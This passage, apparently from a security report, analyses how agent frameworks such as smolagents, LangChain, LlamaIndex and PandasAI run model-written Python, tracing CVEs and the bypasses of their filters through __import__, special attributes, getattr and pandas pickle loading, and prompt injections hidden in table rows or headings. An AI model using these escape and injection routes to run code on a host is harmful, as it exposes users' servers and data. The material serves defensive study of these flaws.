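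The executor also has an allowlist of modules, by default 11 harmless-looking ones such as `math` and `random`, and it stops any `while` loop after a million iterations. Hugging Face knew that a harmless module can contain a dangerous one. Python's `random` module, for example, imports the operating system module as `_os`, which the executor blocks programs from accessing. Hugging Face later made the executor inspect every value that an operation returns, to catch dangerous functions and modules however the program obtained them.

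NVD's *CVE-2025-5120*, published on July 27, 2025, describes an escape from the executor in smolagents 1.14.0 that let attackers use allowed modules and functions to run any code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting smolagents package* (2025) traces the flaw to `evaluate_name`, the part of the executor that looks up names.

A second escape followed in September. It used double-underscore attributes like `__class__`, which the executor did not fully check, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025). NVD's *CVE-2026-4963*, from March 2026, reported that the fix was incomplete. Gaps remained in the code for function calls, `with` statements and combined assignments such as `x += 1`. The executor handles each of these operations in separate code, and each piece needs the same checks.

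These escapes are possible because the executor replaces only part of Python. It runs loops and assignments with its own code, but the numbers, lists and modules it handles are ordinary Python objects with all their usual references to other objects. When a program calls one of their functions, the real interpreter runs it, and the executor can inspect only the arguments and the return value.

Hugging Face reported using the local executor for many purposes without ever seeing damage, which suggests that it handles a model's accidental mistakes well. This does not show that it can stop an attacker. In the same early documentation, Hugging Face said that targeted malicious programs would require a corrupted model, but OSV's record of the September flaw describes an attack through prompt injection, which requires only a page or file that the agent reads.

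Hugging Face has since changed its advice. Its documentation from early 2025 called the executor "more secure" than Python's own interpreter, though "certainly not watertight". Hugging Face's *Python code executors* for version 1.26.0 says the executor is not a security sandbox. Roucher (2026) writes in *smolagents 1.25.0* that it "must not be used as a security boundary".

### What a permitted library brings with it

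Even a flawless executor would have to let the café's program use pandas, or the program could not answer questions about the table. Pandas is a large library whose ordinary functions do much of what a filter is meant to prevent. It can read and write files, download a table from a web address, and evaluate an expression held in a string, which the filter cannot parse. It can also load files in Python's pickle format, which can run code as they load. Like `random`, pandas imports system modules for its own use, so a program may be able to reach them through it.

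An attacker can use functions such as `read_csv` without an escape. A filter can't identify confidential files any better than the model can, and the program may compute the name of the file to open only at run time.

Smaller libraries can be misused too. Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, an image library. If a developer allows it so that an agent can resize pictures, a program can also use it to save 10,000 images and fill the disk. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026) describes a flaw in smolagents 1.24.0 involving `requests`, a library whose purpose is to fetch web addresses. A program could use it for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly.

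*Autonomous AI Agents*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, advises smolagents users not to extend the list of permitted imports. It recommends limiting generated code to logic, mathematics, text handling and tool calls, and writing a separate, constrained tool for each outside service. This advice is sensible, but following it gives up some of the generality that made generated code attractive.

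### Why no filter can be exact

Most of the failures so far came from something a developer had overlooked, but even a careful developer cannot write a filter that makes no mistakes, because computability theory rules this out for a language as general as Python.

Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever open a file. Take any program *H* that does not open files, and build a new program *P*:

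```
P: first run H, then open a file
```

Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program opens a file. Let *P* be a program that runs another program, *H*, and then opens a file. If *H* opens no files itself, *P* opens one only if *H* finishes, so the filter's result for *P* would also show whether *H* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program, so the filter cannot exist. The same argument works for any other dangerous function.

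A filter is safe if it accepts only programs that can never reach a dangerous function. Turing's result means that no filter that always gives an answer can accept all of these programs and reject all others, so a safe one has to reject some harmless programs.

A time limit does not help much. It is decidable whether a program will open a file within ten seconds, but the only general method is to run the program, and the filter was supposed to make running it safe.

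Undecidability means that a safe filter must also reject some harmless programs, so a developer has to ask whether the programs it still accepts are useful. Safe filters are still possible, since one that rejects every program is safe, and so are many less restrictive ones. The attackers who defeated `rexec` and pysandbox used forgotten features and did not rely on undecidability.

Such a strict filter would severely limit data analysis. Even the café's first line, `df["cups"].mean()`, which only computes an average, looks up an attribute and calls a library function. Harder questions need loops, new functions, dates and text. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that strict limits of any kind could damage a framework's ability to do its job.

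### A language small enough to be safe

A good response to these problems is to stop trying to make Python safe and accept a much smaller language. During the pysandbox discussion, Glenn Linderman suggested that a restricted subset with a compiler to enforce it "might still be a useful language" (quoted in Coghlan, 2013, *The pysandbox project is broken*).

For arithmetic, a few lines are enough:

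```python
import ast
import operator

OPERATIONS = {
    ast.Add: operator.add,
    ast.Sub: operator.sub,
    ast.Mult: operator.mul,
    ast.Div: operator.truediv,
}

def calculate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
        left = calculate(node.left)
        right = calculate(node.right)
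        return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](left, right)
    raise ValueError("not allowed")

calculate(ast.parse("1+(2*3)", mode="eval").body)
```

The last line returns 7. The function accepts numbers and four operations, and raises an error for everything else. It resembles the smolagents executor, but here we can show that no escape exists. Every constant is a number, and each operation turns two numbers into another number, so an expression can only produce a number. The numbers still have links to their classes, but an expression cannot follow those links because the language has no syntax for attributes, names or function calls.

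It still needs resource limits. A very long or deeply nested expression can exhaust the memory available to Python's parser, so the developer should cap the expression's length. The example leaves out the power operator because an expression as short as `9**9**9` would keep the server busy for a very long time.

The safety argument still holds if a developer adds square roots, or a function that returns the larger of two numbers, because these also take numbers and return numbers. The developer can also add named columns and a fixed set of operations such as total, average and filter, provided the developer's own code carries out each operation and returns plain values. The model would then write something like `average(cups)`.

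The argument fails once an expression can use a pandas table directly and call any of its methods. The developer would then have to review each method, including what it accepts and returns, and repeat the review for every pandas release. Strings pose a similar risk if the language allows calls to their built-in methods, as RestrictedPython's trouble with `format` showed.

A small language therefore suits an application whose developer can list the operations in advance. For a chain that only does sums, full Python is an unnecessary risk. A small language loses some accuracy on harder questions, since Gao and colleagues found that a calculator helped Codex less than whole programs did. For the café, a list of ten operations would probably cover most questions about daily sales, and the application would have to decline the rest.

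## LangChain's LLMMathChain and PALChain

Two of LangChain's early chains, LLMMathChain and PALChain, used a model to write Python that answered questions about numbers. LLMMathChain did calculations, and PALChain solved multi-step word problems. Both originally passed the model's code to `exec` without checking it. After users and security researchers reported the danger, LangChain switched LLMMathChain to a smaller language. PALChain continued to use full Python, but LangChain added a filter to check the code before running it. Researchers found ways around both changes.

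### LLMMathChain's first version

LLMMathChain originally prompted the model to write a Python program even when the question was a single multiplication. In LangChain's early documentation, the prompt states that the model has "an annoying tendency to just make up highly specific, but wrong, answers" and can now run code instead. The model must use numpy, a numerical library, and print its final answer. The prompt includes one worked example, 37593 times 67, and ends with the user's question. Asked to raise 13 to the power of .3432, the model wrote a short program. LangChain ran it and returned the printed number, about 2.41.

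Nothing limited the program to arithmetic. A user could ask the chain to import a module, call one of its functions and then do a sum, and the model might write a program that did all three. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes this flaw. The entry, dated April 5, 2023, covers every LangChain version through 0.0.131 and lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10.

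An early attempt at a repair, pull request 1119, relied on `eval` (a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code). This stopped some of the published attacks, because `eval` accepts only an expression and an import statement is not one. But Python also has a built-in function that imports a module, and a call to a function is an expression:

```python
eval('import math')                     # SyntaxError
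eval('__import__("math").sqrt(16)')     # 4.0
```

An attacker only had to import a module more useful for an attack than `math`. Other developers soon objected that the patch was incomplete. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, written with the security firm Include Security, calls the patch "almost as bad as the initial problem".

Developers also discussed running the code in a sandbox but could not find one that suited the environments where people use LangChain. In pull request 2943, LangChain instead replaced `exec` with NumExpr, a library for fast calculations on large arrays of numbers. It probably made the switch in version 0.0.142, the first version that the security company Checkmarx lists as affected by a later flaw involving NumExpr.

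On July 10, the blog post *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023) still described CVE-2023-29374 as a critical flaw with no official mitigation.

### NumExpr's own call to `eval`

With NumExpr, the model translated the question into a single expression instead of writing a program, and NumExpr calculated the result. LangChain's current reference page, *LLMMathChain*, gives the example `551368 / 82`, with the answer 6724. The chain could no longer write loops or import modules, which a calculator rarely needs.

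LangChain also tried to limit what an expression could refer to. A user in the forum thread *L6-Agents* quoted its call to NumExpr, which supplied an empty dictionary of global names with the comment "restrict access to globals". A second dictionary added common mathematical names.

According to its *Release Notes*, NumExpr calls Python's `eval` on the text it receives. Expressions could therefore use Python's syntax, including attributes, rather than only the small language that suits a calculator. An empty dictionary does not remove the links from a number to its class and from there to other objects. The short `calculate` function shown earlier avoids the problem by reading the syntax tree itself instead of passing the text to `eval`.

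GitLab's advisory *CVE-2023-39631* (September 1, 2023) records that an attacker could run arbitrary code through NumExpr's `evaluate` function in LangChain 0.0.245. LangChain had removed its own call to `exec`, but NumExpr called `eval` in its own code, where LangChain's developers were less likely to notice it.

NumExpr's developers do not seem to have planned for hostile input. They wrote in the notes for version 2.8.5 that numerous projects "seem to be using NumExpr for parsing user inputs", and added a filter for that reason. It searches the expression for forbidden text, such as a double underscore or a colon. This blocks names like `__class__`, but it also rejected harmless expressions, as keyword filters tend to do. Pandas uses NumExpr for some calculations and puts double underscores in the names of private variables. One user could no longer filter a table by a column called "Mass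 (kg)", because pandas had replaced the parentheses to create an internal name that contained double underscores.

The filter also rejected some numbers in scientific notation. A corrected version, 2.8.6, announced on September 12 (McLeod, 2023, *ANN*), loosened the filter and let users turn it off by setting `NUMEXPR_SANITIZE=0` in the environment. If an application uses both pandas and LLMMathChain, turning off the filter to repair a pandas query may also remove the protection from LLMMathChain.

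LangChain responded in version 0.0.308 by making NumExpr an optional dependency, so developers who did not use LLMMathChain no longer had to install it. The change added no check on the expression passed to NumExpr, so the safety of developers who did use LLMMathChain depended on which version of NumExpr they had. Upgrading LangChain alone would not necessarily replace an old version of NumExpr.

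LangChain had a similar problem in LLMSymbolicMathChain, its chain for algebra. The chain passed text to the `sympify` function of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and `sympify` also uses `eval` internally. Safety's *PyPI* (2024), from a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, records this as CVE-2024-46946, which appeared in September 2024, a year after the NumExpr report. A developer choosing a library to evaluate expressions has to find out how it parses them, because even a mathematics library may pass its input to `eval`.

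### PALChain's two entry points

PALChain could not make the same change, because the program-aided technique it implements depends on letting the model write whole programs.

Developers normally create the chain with one of two functions. `from_math_prompt` is for word problems, and its program defines a function called `solution`, as in the earlier question about pets. `from_colored_object_prompt` is for questions about objects and their colors, and its program stores the result in a variable called `answer`. In both cases LangChain adds a line that prints the result, then runs the whole program with `exec`.

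The public report from 2023 demonstrated the vulnerability with a one-sentence prompt that asked the chain to import a module, use it to list the files in a folder, and then add 1 and 1. The model wrote the import and the command into its program along with the sum. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* advised developers not to expose such chains to user input unless they "really, really know" what they are doing.

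### Four CVE numbers for one flaw

Four CVE identifiers for this flaw appeared within six weeks. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-98* (2023) keeps the original wording of the earliest, CVE-2023-36258. The other three are covered in *CVE-2023-36188* (2023) from the security company Tenable, *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) from OSV, and *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) from GitLab.

| Identifier | Published in 2023 | LangChain version named | Part of PALChain named |
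|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-36258 | July 3 | 0.0.199 | The chain in general |
| CVE-2023-36188 | July 6 | 0.0.64 | The chain in general |
| CVE-2023-36095 | August 5 | 0.0.194 | Both entry points |
| CVE-2023-38896 | August 15 | All before 0.0.236 | Both entry points |

All four identifiers describe the same flaw, in which PALChain runs the model's code without adequate checks. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) and *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) list the same two code changes as GitLab's entry for CVE-2023-38896. Tenable's entry for CVE-2023-36188 links to the same GitHub issue, 5872, and the same pull request, 6003. The entries name different versions, probably because each reporter tested a different one.

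Snyk published three entries, including *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023), and noted in each that it was closely related to the other two. Counting CVE numbers without combining such duplicates would make LangChain's record for this chain look four times as bad.

The databases also list different fixed versions for CVE-2023-36258, 0.0.236 in Snyk and 0.0.247 in GitLab, probably because they count different changes as the fix. Version 0.0.236 added checks on the generated code. GitLab's entry also lists a later code change, which appears to be the removal of PALChain from LangChain's main package. By the end of August the chain was in langchain_experimental, a separate package for research code. The move protected developers who had installed LangChain for other purposes, but it did not make PALChain itself safer.

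### What the checks looked for

LangChain's filter, `PALValidation`, parses the program into a syntax tree before the program runs and looks for the expected result, a function named `solution` or a variable named `answer`. It then searches for import statements and, in the version from summer 2023, for calls to `system`, `exec`, `execfile` and `eval`. If it finds any of these, or if the expected result is missing, the chain stops with an error.

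The check for `solution` helps catch malformed replies, but it does little for security, because the program may contain other statements too. The filter would accept this answer to the question about pets:

```python
print(6 * 7)

def solution():
    return 4 + 6 + 18
```

Python would print `42`, then print `28` after running the line LangChain added. An attacker could add any statement that did not use a forbidden name. Only three entries in the list of forbidden names were useful, because `execfile` is a Python 2 function that does not exist in the versions of Python LangChain supports.

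LangChain also set a time limit, 10 seconds by default. When a limit is set, LangChain's REPL runs the program in a second process and stops it if it takes too long. This protects the application from an endless loop but doesn't otherwise isolate the program. The second process runs under the same account and can read the same files and environment variables, so an attacker's program could copy an access key within the time limit.

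### The missing import function

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found a way past the filter and reported it to LangChain on September 1, 2023. Its researchers used the built-in function `__import__`, which `eval` could not block in LLMMathChain either. The filter rejected import statements such as `import math`, but `__import__("math")` is a function call in the syntax tree, and `__import__` was not among the four forbidden names. The researchers used it to import a module that starts other programs, which let them run commands on the server.

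This became CVE-2023-44467, published on October 9. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes it as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-36258. LangChain fixed it in pull request 11233, which extended the list of forbidden functions. *CVE-2023-44467* by Miggo, another security company, traces the flaw to a single entry missing from that list, which the pull request added.

The official description gives the fixed version as langchain_experimental 0.0.306, but that number belongs to the main LangChain package, which had reached the 0.0.300s by then. The experimental package is numbered separately and was only at 0.0.52 the following February. Safety's *PyPI* (2023) correctly recommends langchain_experimental 0.0.24 or later. A developer with version 0.0.30, for example, would wrongly conclude from the official description that it still lacked the fix.

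### Reaching the same functions through attributes

The extended list still covered only import statements and calls to functions with certain names. A program could get hold of a forbidden function without using either.

A Python function, for example, has an attribute called `__globals__`, which contains the names available to the function. A program that has defined `solution` can use this attribute to find a dictionary of Python's built-in functions and call one of them. The filter missed such a call because the syntax tree represents it as a call to a dictionary item, which the filter did not check. Attributes that link a value to its class and related classes, such as `__base__` and `__subclasses__`, provided further routes.

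GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (February 26, 2024) lists eight special attributes that got past the filter. LangChain fixed the flaw in langchain_experimental 0.0.52 by rejecting these attributes anywhere in a program, even if the program never calls them. LangChain's later source code blocks nine such attributes and adds `compile` to the forbidden functions.

Each repair therefore dealt with the route that researchers had just demonstrated:

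| Version | What PALChain checked | What researchers then used |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.0.236 | Nothing that limited the code | An ordinary import and a command |
| 0.0.236 | Import statements and calls to four named functions | The `__import__` function |
| Experimental 0.0.24 | The same, with a longer list of functions | Special attributes |
| Experimental 0.0.52 | The same, plus a list of special attributes | No later CVE in this series |

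The absence of a later CVE is weak evidence that the filter now works, because researchers may have stopped reporting gaps in a filter that its own developers describe as inadequate. The developers blocked functions that run commands and did not try to protect data. In LangChain's source code for version 0.3, the blocklist omits `open`, so a program can read any file that the application can, with no need for a bypass. It also omits `getattr`, so a program can still reach a forbidden attribute by assembling its name.

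### A vulnerability, or the purpose of the chain?

On August 29, 2023, before Palo Alto Networks reported the first bypass, LangChain's maintainers added a warning to PALChain's documentation that its guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and do not replace a proper sandbox (Gruevski, 2023, *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*). They also warned developers not to use the chain on untrusted input or with elevated permissions.

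Gruevski's reasoning was that program-aided techniques generate code and run it, so a chain that implements them has to run code. Sandboxing Python is notoriously hard, and a working sandbox has to be outside the Python process in which LangChain runs. Gruevski concluded that setting one up "must therefore be the responsibility of the user of this code", meaning the developer who builds an application with it.

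On this view, a report that PALChain runs arbitrary code only describes its intended function. The application developer would be at fault for exposing it to the public without a sandbox.

Include Security reached a less favorable view while reviewing a system for Consumer Reports, which wanted to let people ask questions about its product ratings in plain English. The system used a related LangChain component, an agent for tables. In LangChain's public discussions of attempted fixes, the firm found that developers had suggested several ways to isolate generated code, including a small container, RestrictedPython and WebAssembly, a format for running programs inside a restricted environment. An automated assistant closed three of the discussions without a solution after they went quiet.

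The reviewers objected most to how the problem was then handled. LangChain announced that it was deprecating the dangerous components, which normally means phasing them out, but it moved them to its experimental package, where they still worked as before. Public vulnerability databases listed the problem as fixed in the new version, so a developer could follow their advice to upgrade, see the warning disappear and still have an exploitable application.

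Gruevski's technical argument is sound. The history of `rexec` and pysandbox supports it, as do the two failures of PALChain's own filter within six months. But LangChain could have done more than publish a warning. It could have refused to run generated code until the developer supplied a sandbox, or offered a ready-made connection to one. The warning also came almost two months after the first PALChain CVE, so developers who had adopted the chain earlier had not seen it in the documentation.

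The defense is weaker still for LLMMathChain. The chain was meant for arithmetic, and it could run any program an attacker wanted only because of how LangChain had built it. LangChain was able to remove `exec` and keep the chain, which shows that the chain did not need it. If a task does not need a dangerous ability, the framework that includes it has a vulnerability and should remove the ability. PALChain does need to run code, so the flaw lies mainly in an application that gives strangers access to it without isolation. The framework must still make that danger hard to overlook.

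In LangChain 0.3, PALChain will not start unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_code` to `True`, and the error message explains why. The setting provides no protection once it is on, but developers are now told of the risk before they can expose the chain. LangChain's *pal_chain* reference page now states, as the reporters did, that the chain "is vulnerable to arbitrary code execution" and links to issue 5872.

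### What remains in 2026

Both chains still exist, but LangChain recommends neither for new applications.

LLMMathChain is in langchain-classic, the package that holds the framework's older code. LangChain deprecated the chain in version 0.2.13 and plans to remove it in version 2.0.0. The chain's description in the 2026 version, reproduced by the code documentation service Supermodel, still reads "executes python code to do math", years after the switch to NumExpr.

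Loading PALChain through langchain-classic produces an error. According to Supermodel's *_load_pal_chain()*, the message points to langchain_experimental and includes a warning that the code is "not appropriate for production usage due to security concerns". Developers can still install that package and enable the chain.

LangChain suggests replacing LLMMathChain with an agent that has a calculator tool. The model chooses when to calculate and supplies an expression, which the tool evaluates. Such an agent can be safe if the tool accepts only numbers and a few operations. But the developer now has to write or choose the tool, and one that passes the expression to `eval` would bring back the flaw that LangChain tried to remove throughout 2023.

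## LangChain dataframe agents and LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine

LLMMathChain and PALChain handled questions that contained all the numbers needed to answer them. More often, the numbers are in a table, and both LangChain and LlamaIndex offered components that use a model to write code to analyze it. In LangChain's dataframe agents, the model writes Python, reads the result and can then write more. LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine prompts the model once for pandas code, runs it and returns the answer. Both components ran the code on the application's server, and both received a CVE identifier on August 15, 2023.

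### A model that can try again

Three LangChain functions create these agents. `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` takes a pandas dataframe, `create_csv_agent` takes a CSV file, and `create_spark_dataframe_agent` takes a dataframe from Spark, a system for processing large datasets. All three give the model a Python REPL tool named `PythonAstREPLTool`.

LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe integration* shows a user asking an agent for the square root of the average age in a Titanic passenger list. The model first generated `df['Age'].mean()`, which returned about 29.7. It then generated `math.sqrt(df['Age'].mean())`, which failed because `math` had not been imported. After receiving the error message, the model generated `import math`, repeated the failed line and gave an answer of about 5.45.

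This persistence makes the agent useful but also helps an attacker. The tool accepted an import statement without checking it and kept the module available for the next program. If an injected line fails, the model may repair it, as it repaired the square root calculation. By default, an agent can run for up to 15 rounds with no overall time limit.

### From the constructor to `exec`

Liu and colleagues traced the path from the agent's constructor, the function that creates it, to `exec` with LLMSmith, the analysis tool they built for their study. LLMSmith starts at a sink and works backward. It searches the framework for files that mention `exec`, works out which functions in those files call it, then searches for the callers of those functions. It stops when it reaches a function intended for application developers:

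```
create_pandas_dataframe_agent
    → AgentExecutor
    → PythonAstREPLTool._run
    → exec
```

The difficult step is from `AgentExecutor` to `_run`. `AgentExecutor` runs the agent's loop and calls whichever tool the model has chosen, so its code never mentions `PythonAstREPLTool`. LLMSmith finds the connection by analyzing how the framework's classes are related and where the framework creates objects from them. It finds that `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` creates a `PythonAstREPLTool`, and continues the search from there. A person searching the code for dangerous calls could easily miss this connection.

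The "Ast" in the tool's name sounds like a security check, but the tool only parses a program to separate its last statement from the others. It runs the earlier statements with `exec` and evaluates the last one with `eval`, so the model gets a value back without having to write `print`. For the café's table, the model could send this program and receive `55.0`:

```python
average = df["cups"].mean()
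average
```

### Where the table enters the prompt

By default, the constructor adds the table's headings and first five rows to the prompt as text. The default agent type puts everything into one block of text. Newer types use model providers' tool-calling features, and for these LangChain puts the rows in the system message, which is meant for the developer's instructions.

The system message is a bad place for untrusted data because developers train models to rank that message above anything the user writes. If the café's owner used such an agent, the supplier's note in Monday's row would have more authority than the owner's question.

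A developer can leave the rows out of the prompt by setting `include_df_in_prompt` to `False`. Without them, the model will probably print a few rows to inspect the table, which can bring the supplier's note back into the prompt.

### CVE-2023-39659 and the opt-in flag

OSV's *CVE-2023-39659* (2023) records that an attacker could run arbitrary code through `PythonAstREPLTool._run` in LangChain 0.0.232 and earlier, and rates the severity at 9.8. Liu and colleagues, who reported the flaw, list all three constructors under this identifier because they all lead to the same tool. Consumer Reports found that other components, including LLMMathChain and a chain for querying databases, also seemed to be tied to the identifier, which made the history hard to follow. Since PALChain had four identifiers for one flaw and this identifier seems to cover several components, a count of CVEs can be too high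 or too low.

GitLab's *CVE-2023-39659* (2023) lists versions before 0.0.325 as affected, which suggests that this version repaired the flaw. But the linked code change from October 2023, *Deprecate PythonRepl tools and Pandas/Xorbits/Spark DataFrame/Python/CSV agents* (Yurtsev, 2023), only moved the REPL tools and the agents to langchain_experimental, where PALChain already was. LangChain's description of the change says they were moved because the code "can only be run safely with appropriate sandboxing". A developer who upgraded and then imported the agent from its new location still had the same path to `exec`.

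In mid-2024, Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* added the `allow_dangerous_code` setting to the agents and to PALChain. Both raise an error until the developer opts in. The setting records only the developer's consent, although the application's users and the people whose data is on the server share the risk.

### Langflow gave consent for everyone

Langflow is a tool for building AI applications by connecting components on a screen. Its CSV Agent component uses LangChain's `create_csv_agent`. Langflow's developers hardcoded `allow_dangerous_code=True` in the component, so the setting applied to every application that included it.

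NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (2026) confirms that an attacker could use prompt injection to run Python and operating system commands on the server, and that version 1.8.0 fixes the flaw. OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8. Someone building an application in Langflow would not have seen LangChain's error message, because Langflow had already opted in for them. According to Langflow's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent*, neither the interface nor the environment variables included an option to turn the Python tool off.

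LangChain's default agent type detects a tool request by looking for two lines of text, one naming the tool and the other giving its input. In the advisory's demonstration, the reporter entered two such lines as the question. The model only had to repeat them, and LangChain ran the input as Python.

LangChain's constructor always adds the Python tool, and the setting only determines whether it raises an error first. The advisory instead states that the setting causes LangChain to add the tool. It recommended `False` as the default, perhaps on the assumption that the agent would run without Python, but with that value the agent would not start until someone accepted the risk. `False` is still a better default, but Langflow could not offer a safe version of this agent without isolating the code it runs.

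LangChain warns that the langchain-experimental package, which contains the dataframe agents, "is no longer maintained" and that examples may be broken. The examples on the page with this warning do not set `allow_dangerous_code`, so developers who copy them will get an error in later versions of the package. The quickest way to get past the error is to set the flag.

### PandasQueryEngine asks only once

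LlamaIndex's *PandasQueryEngine* takes fewer steps. According to its source code, it fills in its template with the first five rows by default, calls the model and passes the reply to `PandasInstructionParser`, whose `parse` method both parses the reply and runs the code in it.

LlamaIndex's developers modeled their parser on LangChain's `PythonAstREPLTool`, according to a comment in their code reproduced in HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024). Like LangChain's tool, the parser runs every statement except the last and then evaluates the last one.

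LlamaIndex also removes pandas' default limit of 50 characters on the text displayed from each cell, presumably to give the model complete values. If the supplier's note is in one of the first five rows, the model therefore receives all of it.

Asking only once does reduce the attacker's opportunities:

| | LangChain agent | PandasQueryEngine |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that can contain code | Up to 15 by default | One |
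| Table text that can influence the code | First five rows, and anything a program prints | First five rows |
| When a program fails | The model reads the error and can try again | The application receives the error message |
| Check on the code | None | `safe_exec` and `safe_eval`, added after the first CVE |

A note in row 400 cannot influence the code, because the model writes the program before Python reads that row. Injected text in the program's result could distort the optional second reply, which puts the answer into a sentence, but LlamaIndex doesn't execute that reply. To run code, an attacker has to control the question, a heading or one of the first five rows.

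Liu and colleagues also found PandasQueryEngine harder to attack through its prompt than LangChain's agents, because they had to use more persuasive wording than a plain request.

### The checks in `safe_exec` and `safe_eval`

GitLab's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023) covers LlamaIndex 0.7.13 and earlier, which executed the model's code without checking it. As with PALChain, databases list different versions for the fix. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting llama-index package* (2023) recommends version 0.9.5 or later, while Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-39662 llama-index* (2023) lists every version before 0.9.14 as vulnerable. GitLab links to two code changes, so Snyk and Fluid Attacks may each have counted a different one.

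LlamaIndex wrapped Python's `exec` and `eval` in two functions, `safe_exec` and `safe_eval`. They ran the generated code in a namespace with a limited set of built-in functions and an import function that accepted only listed modules. They also searched the code for names with underscores, to block attributes such as `__class__` that give access to the rest of Python from a harmless value.

OSV's *CVE-2024-3098* (2024), published on April 10, describes a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-39662. The reporter used it to create a file on the server. The record attributes the flaw to insufficient validation in `safe_eval`, but gives little detail about how the bypass works.

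According to NVD's *CVE-2024-3271 Detail*, an attacker could get past the search and run system commands by writing code without underscores. Miggo traces the failure to the list of permitted built-ins, which included `getattr`. The search looked only at identifiers, the names written directly in the code, so it missed names passed to `getattr` as strings. LlamaIndex removed `getattr` and the related `hasattr` from the list in version 0.10.24.

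That closed one route, but the underscore check would be enough only if a program had to use Python's special attributes to reach dangerous functions. Many of these functions have ordinary names, and a program may already have an object that leads to them.

Liu and colleagues report another bypass of LlamaIndex's fix, this one through a third-party library and without a CVE identifier. They tested versions 0.7.13 and 0.10.25. The first had no fix to bypass, so the result must come from the second, by which point LlamaIndex had removed `getattr`. They probably used a technique from their collection that starts with a package the filter permits and follows that package's own imports. Pandas imports the operating system module, so a program can reach that module through ordinary attributes, without an import statement or a name that begins with an underscore.

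### A permitted function that runs code

The security company HiddenLayer found a route to code execution that did not require an escape from pandas. LlamaIndex permitted nine modules. Three were from Python's standard library, for mathematics, time and dates, and the other six were large third-party libraries for data analysis and charts, including pandas.

Pandas can load a pickle file directly from a web address and run any code in it. HiddenLayer pointed out that a program could therefore call one permitted pandas function to download and run an attacker's code. `safe_eval` checked the short expression that made the call and accepted it, but never inspected the downloaded file, which contained the harmful code.

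HiddenLayer's researchers hid their injection in the column heading of a table with one column and one empty cell. The heading was an instruction to ignore the question and return a particular expression. In their scenario, an attacker publishes such a table on a website and waits for somebody to download and analyze it.

An error message quoted in a GitHub discussion shows that a later version of the check rejects private names, certain built-in functions and all imports. The ban on imports would not stop HiddenLayer's method, because LlamaIndex itself gives the program pandas as `pd`.

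A repair would have to specify which pandas functions a program may call, and with which arguments. Even that requires care. After a 2025 CVE, the framework Langroid added a filter to its table agent, but according to GitLab the filter failed, partly because one function returned `False` for invalid input instead of raising an error.

### Experimental code and missing CVEs

LlamaIndex moved PandasQueryEngine out of its core package on April 13, 2024, three days after CVE-2024-3098 was published. *pypi llama-index-core 0.10.29* (2024), a copy of the release notes, lists this as a breaking change. Developers had to install a separate package, llama-index-experimental, and change their import statements. The component is still available in that package, and its constructor has no equivalent of `allow_dangerous_code`, so developers opt in only by installing a package with "experimental" in its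 name.

Besides the warning about arbitrary code execution quoted earlier, the documentation advises against using the component in production without "heavy sandboxing or virtual machines". LlamaIndex's guide mentions that the code goes through "some level of filtering" but gives the same advice. The experimental package also contains PolarsQueryEngine, which works the same way with the Polars table library and has the same warning.

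HiddenLayer reported its findings on June 6, 2024. LlamaIndex replied the same day that its security policy exempts everything in the experimental package from CVEs, because the risk is already known and clearly marked in the documentation. HiddenLayer published the details in August without a CVE identifier.

This policy has some merit. A developer who has read that the component can run arbitrary code learns little from another way to make it do so, and each new CVE followed by a small fix might suggest that the filter had become reliable. But many companies find vulnerable packages with automatic scanners, which compare installed software with databases of recorded vulnerabilities. A scanner that relies on CVEs would not have reported HiddenLayer's finding. The developer would then have to learn of the danger from the documentation, and the code's use of function names beginning with "safe"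 may suggest otherwise.

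## PandasAI's successive restrictions on generated code

PandasAI is an open-source library from the company Sinaptik AI that answers questions about tables by running model-generated code. It does much the same job as LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine, but its developers restricted the code early on, when the corresponding LangChain and LlamaIndex components still ran whatever the model wrote. Researchers have found ways around the restrictions since 2023. In version 3, Sinaptik AI removed its checks on Python code and relied on an optional container instead.

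### From a question to a value or a chart

In its early source code, PandasAI takes the first five rows of the table, anonymizes them by default, and puts them into a prompt with the table's dimensions and the user's question. The model returns a program, which PandasAI cleans and passes to `exec` along with the full table, pandas and a plotting library. PandasAI then evaluates the program's last line to get a value and, by default, calls the model again to turn that value into a sentence.

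Cleaning means deleting statements. Suppose the model answers the café owner's question with this program:

```python
import os
df = pd.DataFrame({"cups": [42, 57]})
print(df["cups"].mean())
```

PandasAI deletes the first line because `os`, the operating system module, is not on its list of permitted libraries. It deletes the second because that line would replace the café's table with a shorter one. The last line then gives 55.0, the correct average, instead of 49.5. PandasAI also runs the program in a namespace that contains only the built-in functions on another list.

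The cleaning step examined only a program's outermost statements, so it missed imports inside functions. The retry feature was a bigger problem because it skipped the cleaning step. When a program failed, PandasAI sent the error message to the model and ran the corrected program, for up to three attempts in all. Deleting an import can itself cause a failure, since later lines may use the module. The model's obvious correction is to import the module again, and PandasAI would not delete the import a second time, leaving the reduced set of built-ins as the only restriction on the program.

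### The bypasses of 2023

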